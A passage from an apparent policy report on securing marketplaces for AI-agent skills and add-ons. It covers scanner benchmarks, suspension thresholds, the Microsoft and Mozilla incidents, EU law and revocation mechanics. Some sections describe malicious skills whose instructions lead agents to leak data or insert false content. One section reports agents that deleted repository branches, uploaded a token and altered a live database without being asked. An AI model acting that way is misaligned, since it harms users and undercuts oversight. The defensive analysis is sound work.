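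The definition of "malicious" matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues required both harmful behaviour and signs of intent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted 534 skills with a critical-level issue, but a warning about a suspicious download does not prove intent, and they didn't have time to review every flagged skill. Treating all 534 as malicious gives a rate of 13.4% instead of 1.9%.

Attacks that don't trigger during testing are particularly hard to classify. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 93% contained triggers that the 60-second run hadn't activated. If that sample is representative, about 3,850 more skills could be malicious, which would raise the malicious share from 0.16% to about 4%. This seems too high, because most of the candidates that behaved suspiciously but that manual review did not confirm as malicious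 were harmless tools such as credential managers.

Experts also disagree about individual skills. Etteib's two reviewers disagreed about 121 of the 359 flagged skills and classed another 80 as tools for security testing. Of the remaining flags, 83% were correct. If every skill in those two groups counts as a false alarm, the figure falls to 36%.

Automated scanners agree even less. *Context Matters* compared five of them on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33. The paper also compared each skill in a separate sample of 2,887 flagged cases with the rest of its GitHub repository, and only 15 still looked suspicious.

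This comparison costs about a cent per skill and could remove many false alarms, but an attacker can prepare for it. The Paperclip attacker copied the genuine project's source code into the look-alike repository, so the skills would have matched the rest of the repository.

Some results are also hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of Liu's 157 malicious skills. They ran the published version of Liu's detection program on those 57, and it detected six.

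### Detector results on MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench because the available collections of malicious skills were small and repetitive. They recovered 703 real ones from ClawHub's history and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. About 87% delivered malware, usually through a fake prerequisite like those in the ClawHavoc campaign.

To cover other attacks, they used a language model to insert known techniques into harmless skills. A coding agent then ran each modified skill in an isolated container for up to six minutes. If the attack depended on code, they looked for evidence such as a connection to the attacker's server. If the attack used only instructions, a second language model usually judged the agent's answer. An instruction attack could pass this test even if the agent recognised and refused it, so "runtime-verified" doesn't always mean the attack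 succeeded.

They kept 3,214 of the 3,757 generated skills. With the 703 real ones and 27 from existing tools' test files, the benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills. For comparison, they added 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as harmless. They tested 12 detector configurations, including these six:

| Detector | Malicious skills detected | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills |
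|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 858 |

VirusTotal's four false alarms probably flatter it, because ClawHub had already used VirusTotal to screen the harmless skills.

The ranking changes on the 703 real skills. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of them, ahead of AI-Infra-Guard at 74.0%. VirusTotal is very good at recognising skills that deliver malware, which make up most of the sample, but it detected only 9% of those that stole credentials. An operator that chose its scanner after ClawHavoc might therefore miss the next kind of attack. This is consistent with the fact that Unit 42 found malicious skills that ClawHub's screening had let through.

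Attacks written as instructions were the hardest for most detectors to catch. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99% of attacks in code but only 75% of those in instructions. It found only 36% of skills that made the agent insert false or biased content into its answers. Harmless skills also tell the agent what to write, so a detector has to determine whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose.

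### Why most alerts can be wrong

As with the daily model tests, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a scanner detects 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An operator runs it on a marketplace where, as in Liu's study, 157 of 98,380 skills are malicious.

- The scanner flags 0.95 × 157, or about 149 malicious skills.
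- It also flags 0.01 × 98,223, or about 982 harmless ones.
- Only 149 of the 1,131 alerts are correct, which is about 13%.

At 15 minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about seven weeks of full-time work to review the alerts from the first scan. Later scans would take much less review time if the operator stored the decisions and reviewed only new or changed findings.

The share of alerts that are correct depends strongly on how common malicious skills are. If about 4,000 of the skills were malicious, as the dormant triggers in Liu's candidates might suggest, 80% of the same scanner's alerts would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. At the rate the Sentry scanner showed on MalSkillBench, an operator would get about 23,000 false alarms to find 154 malicious skills.

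Wang and colleagues found that their tool's alerts were less reliable where malicious skills were rare. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, 95% of the alerts were correct, compared with 65% in the seven catalogues.

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first scanner's. The table assumes that the second check also detects 95% of malicious skills and that the operator acts only when both flag a skill.

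| | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 149 | 982 | 13% |
| Second check independent, with 1% false alarms | 142 | 10 | Just over 93% |
| Second check repeats half the first one's false alarms | 142 | 491 | 22% |

The last row is realistic for two scanners that both flag any skill that reads an API key. A test run, or a reviewer who checks where the data goes, is more likely to be independent of a file scan than a second file scanner is.

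Requiring two methods to agree can also discard many real attacks. Etteib and colleagues scanned the same skills twice with the same larger model as the judge, once using selected passages and once using the full text. The 133 skills that both methods flagged included only three known false alarms. But both methods flagged only 59 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, so an operator that ignored all other alerts would have missed the remaining 72. Reviewing the alerts on which both methods agree first, and the others later, would be safer.

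### Honest agents that exceed their task

An agent can cause serious damage even if it isn't malicious and its package passes every scan. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third that tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to agents taking initiative in ways the user didn't intend.

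To detect this kind of error, somebody has to compare the action with both the agent's permissions and the user's purpose. Suppose a team member asks the invoice add-on to file March's invoices in the shared folder, and it also deletes invoices from last year that it has classified as duplicates. The add-on has permission to change that folder, so the deletion passes a permission check and looks suspicious only when compared with the request.

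Unrequested actions are fairly common. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents at Meta. The researchers defined types of misbehaviour from sessions that developers had marked "Dislike", then used a language model to detect them in about 42,900 sessions from five weeks of normal use. The model flagged at least one type in 29.2% of sessions. Most of the misbehaviour was failure to follow instructions or use tools correctly, which may waste time without doing damage. Unrequested changes, the category closest to exceeding a task, appeared in 6.6% of sessions. The researchers required at least 80% of the model's detections to be correct, so some flagged sessions were probably fine.

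OpenAI has monitored its own coding agents on a larger scale. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, its system covered tens of millions of internal sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and no genuine session reached the highest severity. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, as well as some they had not reported. A marketplace that relied only on user reports would presumably miss similar cases.

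People are also poor at noticing dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval. Hyrax reports a comparison by Anthropic in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

Anthropic uses such a classifier in Claude Code's auto mode to check each action before the agent carries it out. Auto mode became the default on consumer and team plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Adding a second check had a drawback here too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, which gu-log (2026) summarises, it reduced false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly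 be between 9% and 30%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that found a much higher rate. The test's tasks deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. Both results may be accurate, because Anthropic used incidents from real work and the outside test concentrated on ambiguous cases. An operator should therefore not assume that a monitor with good average results will handle unclear requests correctly.

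The host runtime is the best place for these checks because it already has the user's request, which is often more private than anything in the activity log. The runtime can evaluate each action locally and send the marketplace only totals for each package version. If version 1.4 of the invoice add-on made unrequested changes in 120 of 2,000 sessions and version 1.5 did so in 180 of 2,000, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance.

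The new version might still not be at fault, because its users may have given it harder tasks or switched to another model. Nanda and colleagues found that agents using Claude Opus 4.5 made unrequested changes in fewer sessions than those using Claude Sonnet 4.5 (5.2% versus 6.6%), but got stuck in loops more often. Before blaming the package, the operator should compare sessions that used the same model for similar tasks.

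## Choosing between restriction, suspension and revocation

An operator with evidence against a package can warn users, take away one permission, or stop a single version and leave the others running, instead of revoking the package at once. The choice depends on how likely the package is to be harmful, how much damage it could do while somebody checks, and how easily the operator could undo the response. Microsoft got this wrong in February 2025, when it removed a harmless colour theme from users' copies of its code editor and took two weeks to restore it.

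### Seven responses, from a warning to a ban

| Response | Evidence needed | Who can order it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | A credible report or an unexplained alert | Operator, company administrator | Withdraw the warning and tell the same people |
| Block new installations | An alert that a reviewer has read and cannot explain | Operator, publisher; administrator for their own staff | Restore the listing |
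| Remove one permission | Signs that the package misuses that permission | User, administrator; operator if the host runtime enforces permissions | Restore the permission |
| Suspend one version | Harm or a serious vulnerability specific to that version | Administrator, operator, publisher | Lift the order or release a fixed version |
| Suspend the package | Probable harm in several versions, or no way to tell which are affected | Administrator, operator, publisher, authority | Lift the order |
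| Revoke the package | Harm that a second reviewer has confirmed | Operator, authority | Approve it again as a new release, with new access from each user |
| Revoke the publisher | Evidence that the publisher acted maliciously, or repeatedly ignored serious faults | Operator, authority | Verify the publisher again and review every package |

Users can also remove any package from their own devices without giving a reason. An administrator's order covers only one company, so administrators can act on weaker evidence than an operator, whose order would affect everybody.

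MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes such a control for companies that route their agents' model requests through its gateways. The software flags suspected leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges and similar behaviour, but leaves blocking to an administrator, who reads the agent's history and then either clears the flags or blocks the agent. The administrator can undo a block in seconds. The block applies only to models behind gateways that use the policy, so an agent with another route to a model could keep operating.

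Revoking a publisher is the most drastic response because it also stops packages that nobody has complained about. It made sense for the ClawHub account that published 354 malicious skills. If an attacker has taken over an honest publisher's account, the operator should suspend the account and its signing key until the owner regains control.

### When to suspend during a two-hour review

Suppose an alert suggests that the invoice add-on is sending attachments to a stranger, and a reviewer needs two hours to find out. The add-on has 10,000 installations. The operator makes two estimates:

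- If the add-on is malicious and keeps running, it will steal data from another 200 installations during the review, at an average cost of $500 each. The harm is $100,000.
- If the add-on is harmless and the operator suspends it, 2,000 people who wanted to use it will each lose about $5 of working time. The cost is $10,000.

Let p be the probability that the add-on is malicious. Leaving it running has an expected cost of p × $100,000, and suspending it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $10,000. The two are equal when p = 10,000 / (10,000 + 100,000), or about 9%. Above that, suspension is the better choice. In general, the threshold is

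p* = C / (C + H)

where C is the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless package and H is the harm that stopping a malicious one would prevent.

The table gives the threshold for other responses and circumstances, each compared with leaving the add-on alone.

| Response | Harm prevented if malicious | Cost if harmless | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove its permission to send data outside the company | $80,000 | $1,000 | 1% |
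| Suspend it | $100,000 | $10,000 | 9% |
| Suspend it at the end of the month, when five times as many people need it | $100,000 | $50,000 | 33% |
| Suspend it after most of the data has already gone | $20,000 | $10,000 | 33% |
| Revoke it | $100,000 | $400,000 | 80% |

Revocation costs much more because it is hard to undo. Its $400,000 cost includes the same two hours of lost work, $300,000 for 10,000 users to reconnect their mailboxes and rebuild their settings, and $90,000 in lost sales for the publisher. Suspension prevents the same harm during the review, but the operator can lift it in minutes if the add-on turns out to be harmless, which lowers the threshold from 80% to 9%.

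Once the add-on is suspended, revoking it would prevent almost no further harm in those two hours, so the operator can wait for the reviewer. But if the add-on may have copied its access tokens to another machine, the operator should have the tokens cancelled straight away, even though users will have to reconnect.

A response that passes its threshold may still be worse than another available response. If 13% of such alerts are correct, as in the earlier scanner example, leaving the add-on alone has an expected cost of $13,000 and suspending it $8,700. Removing only the outbound permission lowers the expected cost to about $3,500, because it prevents most of the theft while letting people keep matching invoices. Suspension becomes better than this restriction when about 31% of alerts are correct. Operators whose host runtime can't remove permissions individually will have to suspend more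 harmless packages.

The estimate of harm is often the least reliable part of the calculation. If the true harm were $1 million, the threshold for suspension would fall to 1%, and if it were $10,000, the threshold would rise to 50%. Harm is hard to estimate calmly in the first minutes of an incident, so an operator can set thresholds in advance for broad groups of packages. Packages that can read mail or spend money would get a low threshold, and packages that can do little damage and that many people depend on would get a higher one.

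If theft and lost work both build up at a steady rate, extending the review from two hours to four doubles both H and C, so the threshold stays the same. After several days, though, users start to replace the add-on, and the suspension begins to cost the publisher nearly as much as revocation.

### Microsoft and the Material Theme extensions

Material Theme – Free changed the appearance of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and had nearly 4 million installations. According to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*, Amit Assaraf and Itay Kruk of the security company ExtensionTotal reported that it contained malicious code. On 26 February 2025, Microsoft removed it from the marketplace and forcibly uninstalled it from users' editors. Microsoft also banned the developer, Mattia Astorino, and removed all his extensions, which together had more than 13 million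 installations.

The theme did look suspicious. Its code was heavily obfuscated (deliberately made hard to read) and included a tool for starting other programs, which a colour theme shouldn't need. It also contained references to usernames and passwords.

*VS Code Material Theme is Not a Malware* (2025) collects the innocent explanations. Astorino was preparing a paid version and probably wanted to hide some of the code. The references to passwords most likely came from a library that splits web addresses into parts, and the tool for starting programs appeared to be a leftover build script. The post gives the last two explanations without first-hand verification, but notes that nobody had shown the theme contacting a malicious server.

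Microsoft apologised on 12 March and confirmed that the extensions were safe and back on the marketplace. Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president, said that several internal malware indicators had gone off and that "our investigation came to the wrong conclusion". The researchers did not fully agree. In an update to *A Wolf in Dark Mode* (2025), the post that made the original accusation, Koi thanked Astorino for removing a "malicious dependency", which he had called only outdated. Assaraf accepted that Astorino had no malicious intent and thought Microsoft had moved too fast.

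Stopping the theme while somebody checked it was defensible. Losing a colour scheme for a day is a minor inconvenience to a programmer, whereas malware on millions of programmers' computers could be disastrous, so even a modest suspicion would be enough to justify stopping it. The post's author reaches a similar view and objects mainly to how Microsoft explained itself. On the day of the removal, a member of the Visual Studio Code team wrote publicly that Microsoft's researchers had confirmed signs of "malicious intent".

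Most of the harm therefore fell on Astorino, who complained that the decision had destroyed ten years of reputation. An operator has to include that harm in C, but can reduce it through the wording of its notice. If the suspicion proves wrong, a notice that a package is under investigation does much less damage than one that accuses its developer.

### Mozilla's expired certificate

An expired certificate disabled most Firefox add-ons in May 2019, although nobody had ordered this. Mozilla's browser loads only add-ons with a valid signature, and nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the same certificate, which expired early on 4 May (UTC). About 40 to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons, according to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*.

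*Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that Mozilla had already generated a replacement certificate and planned to deploy it. The staff who ran the signing system knew about the expiry but believed that Firefox ignored certificate dates. *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (Mozilla, 2019) attributes part of the confusion to an earlier incident, after which Firefox had stopped checking the dates of a different kind of certificate. Nobody had tested how the browser would behave on a future date.

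Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) reports that Mozilla shipped a fix in under nine hours, and that it took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. An engineer had to drive to the secure site that held the offline root key, and the team lost an hour or two on each failed attempt at a new certificate. The quickest way to deliver the fix was a system for running experiments, which worked only for users who had agreed to share usage data. Some people turned on data sharing to get their add-ons back, and Mozilla then had to delete data it had not wanted to collect.

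Mozilla could restore the add-ons but not all the data they had stored. Those who lost data included users of an add-on that keeps several accounts separate in one browser. An operator should therefore test whether a suspended package comes back with its settings and files intact before treating suspension as reversible.

The damage was limited because each copy of Firefox happened to check its add-ons only about once every 24 hours, at different times for different users. If those checks were evenly spread, only about 36% of running copies would have disabled their add-ons by the time the fix shipped. The true share may have been lower, because Mozilla had quickly sent out a temporary change that stopped further checks.

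### What a second approval, a staged order or an appeal would have changed

Microsoft's decision already had something like two-person approval, since outside researchers made the accusation and the company's own researchers confirmed it. Both groups looked for signs of malice and found the same ones. A second approver would have been more useful doing a different job, such as looking for the most likely harmless explanation and asking the publisher about it.

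Two-person approval can be dangerously slow if the second person is asleep. One on-call employee should be able to suspend a package alone, though revocation can wait for two approvals. A second person should confirm the suspension within a couple of hours. If nobody does, the system should alert somebody more senior and leave the package suspended, because restarting it automatically would help an attacker who acts at night.

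At Mozilla, nobody gave an order that needed approval. A second person could have helped only by questioning what the signing team believed about Firefox. This is what Saint-Andre and Miller mean when they write that the teams did not cross-check their assumptions. Setting the clock forward on a test computer would also have exposed the mistake.

If Microsoft had staged its order, a first stage of 1% would have removed the theme from about 39,000 installations and given Astorino time to respond. But if the theme had been malware, the other 99% would have stayed exposed. Staging suits orders that can wait, such as withdrawing an old version with a vulnerability that nobody is exploiting. When the operator suspects theft, it can suspend the package everywhere at once and stage only the steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting its files.

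A quick appeal would probably have helped Astorino most. He wrote that Microsoft never contacted him before or after the ban, and that he could have fixed the outdated library in 30 seconds. He posted a public complaint on 28 February, and the apology came 12 days later.

Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) describes a more careful process, in which security engineers manually review extensions flagged by later scans or test runs before removing them. By June 2025, Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. If the other 26 were harmless, removing every suspect extension without a review would have been wrong about one time in five.

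### Notice, appeal and reinstatement

Users need to know what stopped, why, and whether they have to do anything. Visual Studio Code showed users only a notice that it had uninstalled an extension "which was reported to be problematic". A better notice for the invoice add-on would state the version, when it stopped, which mail and files it could reach, and whether the operator had confirmed harm or only suspected it. If the add-on might have copied a token, the notice should include instructions for cancelling it, since this is the only step users may have to take themselves.

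The publisher needs the same facts, plus the reason for the decision and a way to challenge it. ClawHub emails publishers when its scanner blocks a version as malicious. According to OpenClaw, a publisher can then download the stored scan results, correct the listing and upload a new version. Publishers who lose their accounts can use a separate appeal form. ClawHub lifts a hold when it confirms a false positive, but its rules set no deadline for that decision.

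Detailed scan results also help dishonest publishers, because they show which lines to change. An operator could tell every publisher which file and behaviour caused the problem but keep the exact detection rule private. If it suspects theft, it might also delay the publisher's notice for an hour or two, until the suspension has reached most devices, to give an attacker less warning.

Somebody who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. The deadline for ruling on it should depend on how disruptive the order is. One working day is reasonable for a suspension, because the package is not running and an honest publisher is losing customers. A revoked publisher can wait longer, perhaps two weeks, since the operator will have reviewed more evidence before acting.

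If the appeal succeeds, the operator should lift the order and repair the damage it caused. Astorino, for example, asked Microsoft to restore his installation counts along with his extensions. People who read that a package was malware may never learn otherwise, so the operator should send a correction to everyone who received the original notice. If the publisher changed the package during the appeal, the operator should treat it as a new version and review it before it runs.

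### Bouzoukas's six duties and two metrics

Bouzoukas proposes six minimum duties for any marketplace that distributes agent extensions:

- It verifies each publisher's signature and tracks versions, so that uploading a package again does not hide where it came from.
- It explains in plain language what an extension can access and do, and by default grants only the permissions the extension needs.
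- It limits risky actions by default and prevents rapid, repeated ones.
- It gives users a readable history of what ran, what access it used and what it changed.
- It has a working kill switch for an extension or a single permission, and the extension actually stops.
- It removes abusive extensions within a stated time and notifies the people affected.

He also wants marketplaces to publish two figures. The first, coverage, is the percentage of extensions with a verified publisher and clear access disclosures. The second, response, is the typical time a marketplace takes to disable and remove an extension after someone finds it malicious. Since a marketplace could manipulate either figure, he wants independent reviewers to check samples of the underlying records.

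Response time depends heavily on whether it is measured from the first report or from the start of the malicious behavior. Vercel removed the Paperclip look-alikes within 12 hours of a report, but they had been malicious for 22 days. Measuring speed alone also rewards overcautious removals, such as that of Material Theme, which would have counted as a fast and successful response. A marketplace should therefore also publish the share of suspensions it later reversed and how long the affected publishers waited for reinstatement.

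Minimum standards can entrench large marketplaces, especially if compliance becomes a proprietary certification badge that smaller rivals struggle to get. Bouzoukas acknowledges this objection but replies that the duties are basic governance mechanisms, which small marketplaces can implement and outside reviewers can verify without special access.

The reply works for publisher checks, disclosures and notices, which need some staff time but no unusual technology. It is weaker for the kill switch and the activity history, because both depend on the host runtime, which an independent catalogue doesn't control. A standard that required every marketplace to have a kill switch would favour companies that own both a marketplace and a runtime, unless it also required runtime makers to accept stop orders from independent marketplaces.

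Bouzoukas argues that governments could introduce these duties without a new law by writing them into contracts for agents used in public services. Regulators of finance and health care could require the same evidence.

### Which legal duties bind a marketplace in December 2026

European law already requires marketplaces to handle reports and explain removals, but most of the new cybersecurity and AI duties fall on developers or do not yet apply.

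| Law | Who has the duty | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Marketplace that hosts publishers' listings | Accept reports of illegal content and give reasons for removals | February 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturer, usually the publisher | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Manufacturer; distributor for some checks | Secure the product; check it before distributing it | 11 December 2027 |
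| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly the provider and deployer; distributor for some checks | Manage risks and oversee the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Businesses generally | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Already in force |

**The Digital Services Act** covers services that store content for other people, which can include app stores. EU guidance on medical apps, summarised in *Guidance Released on Safe Making Medical Device Software (MDSW) Apps Available* (2025), treats app platforms as possible intermediaries under the Act. Article 16 requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. Under Article 17, a host that removes a listing or suspends an account must give the publisher a statement of reasons by the date the restriction takes effect. Astorino complained that he received no notice, which is the kind of failure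 this rule is meant to prevent.

Larger platforms must also let publishers complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and may not let software alone decide those complaints. Small companies are generally exempt from these requirements. The Act sets no fixed deadline for removal, but a host that knows about illegal content can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act promptly. These rules concern listings and accounts, and do not expressly require a marketplace to stop copies on users' devices.

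The Cyber Resilience Act has stricter deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is too broad in stating that "all entities" must now report. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, the page for the official reporting tool, lists only manufacturers and, at a later stage, organisations that support open-source software.

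The European Union's Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. For a third-party package, that is normally the publisher. An operator is the manufacturer of its own software, such as a host runtime. The reporting duty therefore helps when an honest publisher finds that attackers are exploiting a fault, but it does little against a malicious publisher, who is unlikely to report the attack.

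From December 2027, some marketplaces will probably have duties as distributors, meaning businesses that supply a product without changing it. Springlex's *Article 20 Obligations of distributors* (2024) reproduces the rule that distributors must act with due care and check, among other things, that a product carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. A distributor that learns a product does not comply must make sure it is corrected, withdrawn or recalled. ClawHub fits the definition better than skills.sh because it hosts skill files itself.

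The Act doesn't cover every agent package. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under guidance the Commission published in July, the Act covers installed software but generally not software that runs remotely. The Act also applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which would exclude many hobbyists' skills. Because it defines software as computer code, a skill that consists only of written instructions might also fall outside it, although that skill can make an agent leak data as effectively as a script can.

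*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The duties of distributors of high-risk systems follow the same dates. An add-on that matches invoices would normally not count as high-risk.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban applies to those who put the systems on the market or use them for this purpose. A marketplace that learns it is listing such a system would also have to consider its position under the Digital Services Act.

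In the United States, the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices sets no deadline for disabling a package and gives publishers no right of appeal. Bouzoukas suggests that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the duties he proposes, which would give consumers clearer rights than they have now.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case concerns a developer's own models, so it is unlikely to settle what a marketplace owes its users. But a marketplace could also be accused of misleading the public if it advertised a kill switch that it knew only removed listings.

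## Delivering a revocation to every device and service

An operator who revokes a package has to get the order to every place where the package can still act. For the invoice add-on, these include the laptops that hold copies of it, the mail service that accepts its tokens and any other agents it has given access to. No single method reaches all of them. Blocklists and pushed orders only reach devices that are online, and cancelling a token doesn't stop a package from reading local files. A lease eventually stops the package on a device that has lost contact, but it may take hours to lapse. The operator also needs confirmation from the devices and services themselves, because a control service can report success when nothing has stopped.

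### The install record

The operator needs an install record for each copy, because a release record describes what the operator approved but not where the copies went.

| Field | Entry for one copy of the invoice add-on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Installation number | Random number created at installation | Linking the other entries without a person's name |
| Package | Version 1.4 and its file hashes | Finding every copy of a withdrawn version |
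| Account | The finance team's workspace | Notifying the right administrator |
| Device | The laptop's public key and its host runtime | Addressing the order and checking the reply |
| Credentials | The mail service, and its reference number for the team's approval | Cancelling access without storing the tokens themselves |
| Subagents | Each agent that received access from the add-on | Finding agents that depend on it |
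| Last contact | 3 March, 14:02 | Estimating which devices are offline |
| Lease | Lapses on 4 March, 14:02 | Knowing how long an offline copy can run |

To find everything that depends on a package, the operator starts from its identifier:

1. It looks up the affected versions in the release record, along with any other packages that contain the same files.
2. It finds every installation number linked to those versions.
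3. It lists the devices, credentials and subagents for each installation.
4. It sorts the list by who has to act, such as the makers of host runtimes, the services that issued tokens and the companies that run remote subagents.

Much of this information is sensitive, so the marketplace could store only the installation number, the version and an address for sending orders. The host runtime would keep the rest and look it up when an order arrived. Even this short record would have let Vercel warn people who had installed the Paperclip look-alikes. It would not cover copies that people took directly from GitHub, which a runtime can recognise only by comparing their hashes with a blocklist.

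### Which subagents lose access

A subagent is an agent that receives part of another agent's task, usually with some of that agent's access. Suppose the invoice add-on gives a PDF-reading agent access to the shared folder, and the team's expenses agent independently gives it the same access. The add-on also uses a currency converter that another company runs. When the operator revokes the add-on, the converter should lose its access, but the PDF reader still has permission from the expenses agent.

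Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a rule. They treat each grant of access as an arrow from one agent to another. If G is the full set of arrows and e is the one the operator withdraws, the agents that lose access are

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where "reach" means every agent that somebody can get to by following arrows from a trusted starting point, such as the user. A program makes the list once with the withdrawn arrow and once without it. Any agent that appears only on the first list loses access.

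Simpler methods stop too much or too little. If the operator stops everything downstream of the add-on, the expenses agent loses its PDF reader. If it stops only the subagents in its own system, it misses the other company's converter. Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one subagent received access from more than one agent, and in eight the sharing crossed organisations. These were test workflows, so the figures don't show how common sharing is in business use.

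The operator should also withdraw related grants in a single calculation. If it revokes both the add-on and the expenses agent but calculates the effect of each separately, the PDF reader will appear each time to still have permission from the other, even though it should stop.

The rule determines only which agents still have permission, so an agent that passes it may still be unsafe. If a malicious add-on may have given the PDF reader harmful instructions, the operator should suspend the reader too, even though the expenses agent still authorises it.

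Revoking one agent without cutting off others requires each agent to have its own identity. In a test in *Optional Traps* (2026), several AI agents attacked a gateway, a server that checks agents' requests before passing them on. Each agent signed its requests with its own identity. The gateway revoked three of them as soon as they used a decoy credential and refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access. If the agents had shared one key, the gateway would have had to cut off every agent. In another run, it revoked a legitimate agent that had the correct key but chose to use the decoy.

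### Blocklists

A blocklist is a file of withdrawn packages that each device downloads and checks for itself. Mozilla's *AMO Blocklist* describes how this works for Firefox add-ons:

1. A member of staff selects the add-on and the versions to block. A hard block disables the add-on completely, while a soft block lets the user turn it back on.
2. If the add-on has more than about 100,000 daily users, a second member of staff must approve the block.
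3. Every six hours, a program checks for changes and publishes them, usually as a small file of differences.
4. Each browser downloads the changes.
5. The browser looks up the identifier and version of every installed add-on and disables any that match.

Mozilla compresses the full list into a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether a version is on the list without storing every name. The filter is reliable for versions that existed when Mozilla built it, but it can misreport newer versions as listed or unlisted. An agent marketplace using the same technique would have to publish updates often enough to cover new releases.

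Browsers normally learn about a new list from a push notification. According to Mozilla's *Remote Settings*, they also check on a 24-hour timer. If the notification fails, a browser that stays open could run a blocked add-on for about 30 hours after the block is approved, with up to six hours before the list is published and up to 24 more before the next check.

The fallback needs testing too. A developer said on Mozilla's bug tracker that the daily check should work even when a user has turned off push notifications. The user who reported the problem replied that none of his installations with notifications off had downloaded the revocation files for website certificates, including some he had used for months.

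### Pushed orders

With a pushed order, the operator contacts the devices instead of waiting for them to download a list:

1. The operator signs an order that contains the package, the versions, the action and a serial number.
2. A delivery service sends it to every device that is online and keeps it for the others.
3. The host runtime checks the signature and confirms that the serial number is higher than the last one it received. Otherwise, an attacker could resend an old order that lifted a suspension.
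4. The runtime saves the order, so that a restart does not bring the package back, and then stops the package.
5. The runtime returns a signed receipt. The operator keeps sending the order until the receipt arrives.

A revocation order can reach a device in seconds, but an attacker who controls the device's connection can discard the order, and the device will not know that it missed anything. The same problem arises in cars that exchange safety messages. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes putting revocation orders inside heartbeats, regular messages that a secure component in each car expects to receive. An attacker who blocks the order must then block the heartbeat too, and the car can notice that it is missing.

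### Cancelling tokens

Cancelling a token blocks a package's access to the outside service, even if the device is offline or its host runtime fails to carry out revocation commands. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard method. OAuth is the system behind the approval screen the finance team used to connect the add-on to its mailbox. The program that received the token sends it to a revocation address, and the server that issued the token checks that the token belongs to that program before invalidating it.

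The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends supporting it for access tokens. This matters because services check access tokens in different ways. Some access tokens are reference numbers that the mail service has to look up with the issuer, so it detects a cancellation immediately. Others are self-contained, carrying the permissions, the expiry time and the issuer's signature, so the mail service can check them without contacting anyone.

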